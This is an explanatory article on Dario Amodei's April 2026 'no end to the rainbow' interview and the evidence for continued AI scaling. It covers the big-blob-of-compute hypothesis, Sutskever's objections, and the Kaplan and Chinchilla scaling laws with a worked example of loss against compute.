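# Dario Amodei's "no end to the rainbow" interview and the case for continued AI scaling

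## What Amodei told the Financial Times in April 2026

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. In April 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI could keep improving through sheer scale, that there was "no end to the rainbow", and that Anthropic saw no slowdown. He also discussed software security, Chinese competitors, jobs, a quarrel with the US military, regulation, and what the very rich owe to everyone else. The remark about scale matters most because nearly everything else he predicted depends on AI continuing to improve.

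Amodei worked at Google Brain, an AI research group, and then at OpenAI, where he became vice-president of research and led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The following year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he left because he wanted to build a model people could trust more.

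By April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion, roughly double the $183 billion given in Fortune's earlier profile, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, and observers expected it to go public. Earlier that month it had announced Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos"), a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes chief executives from outside the technology industry discussing the model at a conference in Washington, some plainly frightened.

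The interview appeared around 17 April, two days after Albergotti's piece. John Thornhill, the Financial Times' innovation editor, interviewed Amodei at an Italian restaurant in San Francisco for "Lunch with the FT", the paper's long-running series of interviews over a meal. The headline, as given in the show notes to the paper's *FT Tech Tonic* podcast, was "I don't want AI turned on our own people", which came from the military quarrel.

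### Compute, training and types of model

An AI model of the kind Anthropic makes is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations. A developer gets more compute by buying or renting additional specialised chips and running them for longer, so the amount it can use depends fairly directly on how much money it spends. In a paper on competition between the US and China, Anthropic called compute "the most important ingredient" for building leading models.

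Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text and other data gives the model a broad command of language, facts and computer code. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model tries tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training shifts it towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. When Amodei talks about scaling, he means both stages.

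A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be a cheap one this year. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Claude is not open-weight. Anthropic keeps the parameters and lets customers send requests to the model, so it can refuse a customer, block a type of request or withdraw a model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on the day of release, which is why open-weight models come up whenever Amodei talks about Mythos.

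### The claims

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* quotes his remark on scaling, which other outlets repeated: "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow." Amodei added, "We don't see anything slowing down." He said the "big blob of compute", his name for the idea that ability comes mostly from giving simple methods more computing power, had a long way to go.

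Lapshin and Kotova, who summarised the interview for the investors' news site Oninvest, presented the rainbow remark as a response to talk that a bubble in AI investment was about to burst. Such talk was common that spring, including within the AI industry. One Financial Times headline for its podcast series quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, calling AI investment "bubble-like".

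Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some 27 years old, in operating systems and web browsers. Amodei thought it would be dangerous for a single company or country to control such a tool, and he gave this as a reason for sharing it with partners who could repair the flaws first. He expected Chinese developers and open-weight models to match Mythos within six to twelve months.

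Amodei said that AI can only "diffuse at the speed of trust", that trust was scarce, and that the industry had not yet delivered the benefits it kept promising. He wanted companies to make the gains large enough to pay for dealing with the coming disruption, rather than deny it. Accounts of the interview differ on where he made his best-known forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Wombatech says he made it over lunch, while Lapshin and Kotova trace it to an essay he published in January 2026. But Alex Kantrowitz was already asking him about it in a July 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed.

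The dispute with the Pentagon was over how it could use Claude. Defence officials wanted a contract covering all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. Thornhill later said that Amodei was nevertheless hawkish on China and rather excited by the thought that democracies could use Mythos to help "dissolve" authoritarian regimes.

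Amodei favoured regulating AI like cars and aeroplanes, which are valuable but kill people when manufacturers build them badly. He wanted mandatory testing of AI models and suggested that a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed non-profit, could set standards comparable to rules on brakes and seat belts.

### Two readings of the rainbow

"No end to the rainbow" could mean that more compute will always make models more capable, however much a developer has already used. It could also mean that no slowdown is visible yet, and only this second claim is an observation.

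Nobody can have observed endless returns. Training runs cover only the range of compute that developers have paid for so far, and a curve that is smooth over that range can still bend beyond it. Returns might also never fall to zero but become too small to justify the next data centre, in which case scaling would stop even though further returns were possible. "We don't see anything slowing down", by contrast, is a factual claim about what Anthropic had found in its own training runs and tests up to April 2026, and outsiders can check at least part of it against the models that the company releases.

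Amodei's earlier statements give some support to both readings. In the 2023 Fortune interview he recalled that he and his colleagues had believed more compute would keep making models better, with "almost no end to this", which is close to claiming unlimited returns. In 2025 he told Kantrowitz, more cautiously, that both pretraining and reinforcement learning were scaling and that he saw nothing to block them. In February 2026, two months before the lunch, he gave the Dwarkesh Podcast an interview titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. By "the end" he meant reaching AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he thought was only a few years off, so the title doesn't quite contradict the rainbow remark. Still, someone who expects the steep part of the curve to finish soon probably doesn't believe in literally endless returns, so the modest reading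 fits his record better.

Most of his other claims require only this. For rivals to match Mythos within a year, or for AI to displace office workers within five, progress has to continue for that long. The bubble is an exception because investors are paying now for equipment that must earn back its cost over a longer period, so the absence of a slowdown in April 2026 gives them less information than they would like.

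Even on the modest reading, "slowing down" is vague. Amodei (2026) had argued in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that public opinion swings every few months between excitement and the belief that AI is "hitting a wall", while there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase" in its underlying ability. Glenn Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputing, commented that this makes scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its compute, jagged close up and smooth only from a distance. He compared it to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which the chip industry kept going by reinterpreting it. The objection is a good one, because if a bad half-year always counts as short-term variation, no half-year could ever count as a slowdown. The claim is testable only if it specifies a measure and a period.

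Amodei also sees the absence of a slowdown as a cause for concern. In September 2026, he told CBS News that the exponential pace was a "warning sign" and that "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

### Billionaires in a new gilded age

Amodei told Thornhill that the United States was living through another Gilded Age, the period of fast growth after the Civil War, roughly from the 1870s to the 1890s, when industrialists such as Cornelius Vanderbilt and John D. Rockefeller built unprecedented fortunes. According to Lapshin and Kotova, he described a small number of billionaires, himself among them, as extraordinarily lucky, and said that their luck obliged them to give something back without expecting thanks. He said this obligation would stand even if the press accused him of tormenting puppies. He was harshest about technology billionaires who resent their press coverage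 and respond by buying media companies, which he likened to buying the judge. He declined to name anyone, and Thornhill recalled him alluding to "chaos agents" and leaving readers to guess who they were.

Amodei had made similar points before. In the January essay he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and pointed out that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, before most of AI's economic effect had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported the warning, and also that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei wanted government to act too, preferably through a progressive tax, either general or aimed at AI companies' profits. A separate Fortune (2026) article on the essay noted that he addressed part of his case to the wealthy people who would oppose such a tax.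 A month later he expressed unease that control over AI had ended up with a few companies almost overnight and almost by accident, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

What billionaires owe is a moral question that evidence about AI won't settle, but the economic part of the argument depends on the scaling claim. A special tax on AI profits raises money only if there are profits, and in January, as Fortune pointed out, Anthropic and most other companies that only built AI models were losing a lot of money. Outsiders can at least hold the co-founders to their pledge. Most of the wealth in question is presumably Anthropic shares, so the sum they have promised rises and falls with the company's valuation.

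### Thornhill's assessment and Anthropic's interest

Thornhill discussed the lunch on the Financial Times podcast on 6 May, in an episode available as a transcript in StationLM's *AI Labs* (2026). He had found Amodei intense, "laser focused" on building superintelligence, and very well prepared, to the point of refusing to discuss rivals as individuals. Amodei laughed when Thornhill suggested that the alarm over Mythos was marketing. Thornhill thought that frightening people would be an odd way to sell a product. His colleague Cristina Criddle, who covers AI for the paper, took the suspicion more seriously. She said that Anthropic's previous model, already on general sale, could do much of what Mythos did, and that fear might attract customers. Fortune (2025) had already listed several critics, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who say that the company's warnings serve its own interests.

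The same suspicion applies more strongly to Amodei's claim that there is "no end to the rainbow". Anthropic buys compute with investors' money, and investors supply it because they expect each larger model to be worth more than the last. A chief executive preparing to list such a company could hardly tell an interviewer that scaling had begun to disappoint. News came on 20 April, days after the interview, that Amazon would invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic on top of an earlier $8 billion, according to a briefing beside The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. None of this makes the claim false. Amodei sees results from unreleased models that outsiders don't, and his company is staking its future on what he says he sees. But his word alone is weak evidence, so the claim has to be judged mainly on public evidence.

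Thornhill's larger worry was what the money does to the company. He credited its founders with a noble purpose but described an "inexorable logic" in which staying at the frontier takes vast amounts of capital, every new shareholder expects a return, and each funding round makes Anthropic a little more like any other company. Dubach is harsher in *Two Anthropics*, arguing that a laboratory founded to pull its rivals towards safety had become the most aggressive scaler of them all. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, raised a similar concern when he resigned from Anthropic, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

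The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence against Thornhill's logic, or at least against the idea that it is already inexorable. Anthropic could have kept its government contracts by accepting the phrase "all lawful purposes", but it refused. Thornhill doubted that the company could successfully list on the stock market while still fighting the government in court.

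## The "big blob of compute" hypothesis

In 2017, before Anthropic existed, Amodei wrote a document at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that a few basic inputs drive progress in AI and that clever techniques matter very little. In February 2026, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that he still believed this and had seen little evidence against it.

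Outsiders know the document mainly from his descriptions, which vary. When he first discussed it with Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he had shown it to only a few people. He listed seven factors then, including the size of the model and the "symmetries" of its design, and couldn't remember the last one. In 2026 he again counted seven, but left out model size and symmetries and included the length of training. He never meant the list to be exact and said there could as easily be five factors or nine. His dating of the document is also slightly imprecise. He recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so he may be thinking of results he saw inside the company.

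### What goes into the blob

The 2026 list consists of raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep training numerically stable.

Compute limits how large a model a developer can train and how much data the model can process. Amodei described the effect of size to another podcaster, Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024). A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a noun and a verb, but the ones it combines make no sense together. A somewhat larger network writes sensible sentences that don't add up to a paragraph. His explanation, which he called pure speculation, was that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and a bigger network captures more of the tail.

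A large model with too little data starts to memorise its examples, a failure known as overfitting, and stops improving on text it hasn't seen. If training ends too early, the model misses much of what it could have learned from the data. Amodei compared model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. Model size and training time overlap with compute, the first item on his list, because developers use compute mainly to train bigger models and to train them for longer.

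Of these inputs, he illustrates breadth of data best. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of fiction, and getting better at fiction did little to improve its performance on other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered web pages people had linked to on Reddit, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression.

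The objective is the quantity a model is trained to improve. It has to keep rewarding improvement however good the model becomes, and next-word prediction does this unusually well. A model needs arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals". It needs some grasp of what characters believe to continue a story in which one moves an object while another is out of the room. Amodei said in 2023 that with a poor objective "you won't get anything", however much compute a developer uses.

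The last two items, normalisation and conditioning, concern the numerical stability of training. Training passes values through many layers of calculation, and if they grow or shrink at each layer, the adjustments to the model become too large or too small to be useful. Normalisation rescales the values to prevent this. Conditioning describes how unevenly the model's error responds to different parameters. In a badly conditioned model, an adjustment that suits one parameter is far too big for another. These problems can be mistaken for a limit on scaling. Amodei told Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to level off until researchers found and fixed the numerical problem.

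The transformer is a harder case for the hypothesis. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and nearly all current language models use it. Earlier recurrent networks read text in order and carried a running summary forward, so they tended to lose information from much earlier in the text. A transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. Patel suggested in 2023 that scaling up the older networks would never have produced that year's Claude. Amodei agreed that a bad design could keep compute from being effective, and he described better designs as clearing away obstructions. That is a reasonable description of the transformer, but if every invention that works counts as clearing an obstruction, the claim that clever technique matters little becomes true by definition.

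### From speech recognition to GPT-3

The idea began with Amodei's work on speech recognition. He joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese search company Baidu in late 2014, as a newcomer to AI, and was told to build the best speech recogniser he could. He had plenty of data and chips, so he tried the obvious things: more layers, more data and longer training. All of them helped consistently, though he took no precise measurements. He assumed that this was a quirk of speech until he saw the same pattern in systems that played the video game Dota, and then in robotics. Many people regarded robotics as a counterexample, but he attributed its slow progress to a shortage of data. Around the time OpenAI was founded, he also met its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn".

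GPT-1 persuaded him that language was where to apply this. There was an enormous amount of text to learn from, and a little further training could adapt a text predictor to quite different tasks. He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2, in 2019, made him confident. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote that many people, himself included, had expected diminishing returns at that size, but the returns hadn't diminished.

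Amodei himself underestimated how much pretraining could still improve models. After GPT-3, he thought that models had already captured much of the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making them bigger. His case for scaling has always rested on trends that have continued so far. He admitted to Fridman that there is "nothing but inductive inference" to support the expectation that the next two years will resemble the last ten.

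### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years the most effective methods were general ones that could use more computation. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and a simpler method with far more computing power eventually overtook them. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributed this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation.

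He and Amodei agree about hand-built knowledge, but Sutton's argument covers decades and gives no guide to whether the next data centre will pay for itself. He also hardly discusses the supply of data, which takes up two places on Amodei's list. They differ over design as well. Sutton named symmetries among the things that researchers should leave systems to discover, whereas Amodei's 2023 list required a design with the right symmetries built in. (Sutton did allow that modern vision networks build in a few.)

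Patel, who had interviewed Sutton in 2025, told Amodei that Sutton was sceptical of language models. He paraphrased Sutton's objection as being that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-made exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet.

### Reinforcement learning and the smooth curve

Amodei answered that reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. Developers began with a narrow set of tasks, mainly mathematics contests, as GPT-1 had begun with fiction. They then added code and are now adding many other kinds of work. He expects this breadth to help models generalise, as it did with GPT-2, so the particular skill learned from an exercise in using office software is secondary. He also said that scores rise with the logarithm of training, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and that Anthropic sees this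 across a wide variety of tasks. But he gave no figures, and Patel pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known.

*The Adolescence of Technology* relies on the same belief in regular curves when it claims that progress is smooth. Lockwood thought this progress looked jagged close up. In 2023, Amodei had given Patel a possible reason for the jaggedness. He said that a model's average error in predicting text is extremely regular, while particular abilities can arrive abruptly, much as climate is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Even abilities that appear abruptly can develop gradually. For example, the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer to a sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand well before the model starts getting the sum right.

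This explains how both descriptions could be true, but it doesn't establish the essay's claim. Prediction error is known to fall smoothly, but the essay is about cognitive ability in general, which is much harder to put on a single scale. Amodei supported the claim by noting that three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. That comparison shows very fast progress, but two points can't show that the progress between them was smooth. The essay also forecasts that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, but only if the exponential continues, which Amodei wrote "is not certain". Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) included that qualification.

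### What "the end of the exponential" meant

In his February interview, Amodei used "the end" to mean the arrival of his "country of geniuses", models that surpass the best humans in most fields. He saw it as the next stage for models that had advanced from the level of a clever school pupil to that of a university student and then to professional work. He was about 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three.

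Near the end of the interview, Amodei told Patel that the exponential would continue even after the country of geniuses arrived, and that developers could keep making models smarter. But he suggested that the extra intelligence might stop being useful, since harder and harder mathematics may not matter much to anyone once AI has solved human biology.

Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei acknowledged practical limits to scaling. He said compute was growing about threefold a year and thought AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. Ten years of tripling would multiply compute by about 59,000, while an economy growing at 20% would become only about six times larger. Chips get cheaper, but not nearly fast enough to close that gap, and he accepted that the size of the economy would eventually cap spending. He also said that returns are logarithmic, so beyond a certain budget each extra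 dollar of training buys less than the one before. If so, steady progress from compute requires compute to keep multiplying. Once it stops multiplying, progress from that source would slow sharply, though better methods could still improve models.

### Sutskever's objection

The most serious challenge comes from Sutskever, who told Amodei that models just want to learn. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that research ideas had now become the limit again.

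Sutskever didn't deny that scaling had worked. Pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, because they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model. But the data is finite, so companies have moved to reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute for little learning per attempt. Sutskever doubted that this was the most productive use of their machines. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything.

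His deeper point was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described a coding assistant of the time that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought the first back while fixing the second. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A classmate who does nearly as well after 100 hours, he said, will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make the problem worse by choosing training exercises that resemble the tests they want to score well on.

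Sutskever granted that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours draws on abilities that are millions of years old. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for those. He concluded that people probably have a better learning method, which more compute won't supply.

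The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that, three days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. This puts him closer to Amodei than the headlines suggested. Both expect scaling to keep working, but they disagree about whether it will lead to a system that can learn as a person does. Sutskever also has a commercial interest in this view, since his company has less compute than its largest rivals and needs ideas to matter more.

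In February, Patel pressed Amodei on the two weaknesses Sutskever had raised, generalisation and learning on the job, though Amodei didn't mention Sutskever by name in his answers. Amodei conceded that models need trillions of words where people need far fewer, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He argued that a model starts from random numbers, so its training has to provide some of what evolution built into the human brain. That doesn't answer Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming, for which evolution did little to prepare people. Amodei's better reply is that a trained model can learn quickly from the material it is given, and that the million or so words it can take in at once would take a person days or weeks to read.

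Patel cited his video editors as an example of learning on the job, because they spend months picking up his tastes and his audience's. Amodei replied that coding assistants seem to manage without this, because they can read a whole codebase before they start. Patel objected that a codebase is a written record of what a programmer needs to know, and that most jobs have nothing like it. Neither clearly won the argument. Amodei thought existing methods might be enough but allowed that there might be gaps. He saw a good chance that within a year or two developers would solve continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use. He also recalled earlier supposed barriers that had disappeared as models grew, such as the claim that models could handle syntax but never meaning. Those cases are some evidence for his view, but they don't prove that the next barrier will fall, and he acknowledged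 that some barriers, including the need for data, had been real.

### What would refute the hypothesis

Patel asked Amodei in 2023 how he would explain a plateau. Amodei said developers might run out of data or compute, though he wouldn't bet on either. If a much bigger model was no better and every alternative design had also failed, he would suspect that next-word prediction was the problem and turn to some form of reinforcement learning. But his list of inputs already includes a suitable objective, so even that result would not refute the hypothesis.

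A fair test has to rule out these excuses in advance. Suppose a developer raised compute tenfold, and then tenfold again, increasing model size and data to match, with stable training and an objective that still distinguished better answers from worse ones. If the larger models were no better at unfamiliar tasks, the hypothesis would be wrong. Only a few developers can afford this experiment. A disappointing product launch or a company running out of money wouldn't show that the hypothesis is wrong.

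The claim that technique matters little could be wrong even if the curves kept rising. Amodei estimates that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by age 18. If someone found a learning method that matched the best models using about that much text and a small fraction of their compute, Sutskever would have been right about where the limit lay. Amodei might say the discovery removed another obstruction, but removing it would have mattered more than adding compute.

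Amodei's extension of the hypothesis to reinforcement learning is the easiest part for outsiders to check, because it predicts that broader training will improve models at tasks they weren't trained on. Outsiders could test this on tasks with no automatic way to score the answer, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Amodei says that skill is already carrying over to these tasks, though his small remaining doubt is also about them. The parallel with GPT-2 would fail if models kept improving at mathematics and code but not at these tasks.

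## What more compute buys in pretraining

Amodei hypothesized that more compute would make models better, but he didn't specify by how much. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) quantified the improvement. Amodei was one of its ten authors and guided the project. A year later, he and coauthors Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown were among the founders of Anthropic.

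### Loss and power laws

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* measures how poorly those probabilities predict the text. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model was certain of the right token, the loss on that token is 0. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in ten gives 2.30. An average loss of 1.94 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about seven tokens every time. Researchers calculate the loss on text that the model hasn't seen, so that memorising doesn't help.

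Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a *power law*: multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) notes that this gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. In the 2020 results, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

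The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages. The loss fell as a power law with model size, data and compute, in each case provided that the other two weren't limiting performance. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. This supports Amodei's view that clever design matters little, although every network in the comparison was a transformer. The trends showed no sign of levelling off at the top of the range, but the researchers wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

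### How Chinchilla changed the advice

The compute for a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. According to the 2020 results, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Companies followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

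Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was the wrong balance. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go with about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many training tokens.

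They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and the small adjustments near the end reduce the loss noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and taken some of their readings partway through, before those final adjustments, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and very small models give different projections from larger ones.

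To test the new advice, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter. It did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Its score was also above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023.

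### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a reader can't be sure what a novelist will name the next character. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

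For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, a developer could train a model of 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms would fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. The total loss would fall by less than 4%, but the part above the floor, which is the only part training can reduce, would fall by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175.

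That first fall is 0.072, and the table shows how much compute it takes to repeat it. The last column is based on an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is faster than the threefold growth Amodei described to Patel.

| Loss | Compute, compared with the row above | Compute, compared with Chinchilla | Years to get there from the row above |
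|---|---|---|---|
| 1.937 | – | 1 | – |
| 1.865 | 10 times | 10 times | 1.4 |
| 1.793 | 35 times | 350 times | 2.2 |
| 1.721 | 3,500 times | 1.2 million times | 5.1 |
| 1.649 | impossible | impossible | never |

The last row is impossible because it lies below the floor. Every row above it is reachable in principle, and the curve keeps falling as a developer adds compute. In that narrow sense there is no end to the rainbow, but each equal step down takes a growing multiple of the compute used for the one before.

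The column of years helps explain why someone inside a leading company might see no slowdown. As long as compute keeps multiplying, the steps take longer but don't suddenly stop. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations, roughly 850 times as many as Chinchilla's. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining with 2022 methods, the run would fall between the 1.793 and 1.721 rows, where the compute required rises most steeply.

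The floor is much less certain than the table suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the published constants had made the fit worse. The new formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio DeepMind used, whereas the original implied about 70.

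The advice about balance still holds, and other groups have reached it independently. With the new constants, ten times the compute takes the loss from 1.97 to 1.92 and cuts the reducible part by 34%, which is slightly better than before. But the higher floor leaves less to gain. A second drop of the same size would take a further increase in compute of about 50 times, and a third would be impossible. Two fits to largely the same experiments thus give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall, so neither floor is a reliable guide to where the gains from pretraining end.

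### The supply of text

Chinchilla made data a much more pressing problem. Its results imply that a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on about 216 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, where they did the work, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Developers could run out sooner if they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which they have good reason to do because small models are cheaper to run.

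Usable text on the internet grows by less than 10% a year, while training datasets more than double in size, according to *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025), a feature in the journal Nature. That doubling is roughly what the balance rule requires, since fivefold growth in compute calls for 2.2 times as much data. More websites are also blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies.

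If compute kept growing but data stayed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula's data term would stay at 0.163 however large the model became. The formula estimates that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85, barely better than the 1.86 from a balanced tenfold increase in compute.

One way around this is to train on the same text more than once. The formula can't predict how well that works because it counts repeated tokens as new, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Repetition eventually leads to overfitting, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that developers can delay this with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising. Combining the predictions of several models also got more out of the same text, as did training a new model on the output of an earlier one. All of these methods use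 extra compute to make up for missing data.

Another way is to have models write the text. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns existing documents into new training material. In experiments on mathematics, models trained on this material improved along a predictable curve, but the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens, far less than Chinchilla used. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared different mixtures in models with a billion parameters. Synthetic text alone did no better than ordinary web text and much worse than a mix of the two. For textbook-style material, a mix with one third synthetic text worked better than one with two thirds.

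These results suggest that synthetic text can add to the supply of human text but can't yet replace it. They come from small models, though, and leading developers publish little about how they make synthetic data. Choosing text more carefully may matter as much as finding more of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs and training methods. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla's, so the ratio may well differ for large models.

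### Whether the laws hold for the largest models

The best recent public test comes from Marin, an open project for building language models, which trained a series called Delphi in 2026. Its researchers fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and published a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, and the forecast was accurate to within 0.2%. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute than the largest model. Publishing it in advance matters because it is easy to find a curve that fits known results.

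But the largest Delphi run used 10²³ operations, about 5,000 times fewer than Grok 4's. *Skaling* (2026) tests a refined version of the formula, but only on models of up to 25 billion parameters. Only the companies that train frontier models can check the laws at the largest scales, and until recently they published almost nothing about their models' losses.

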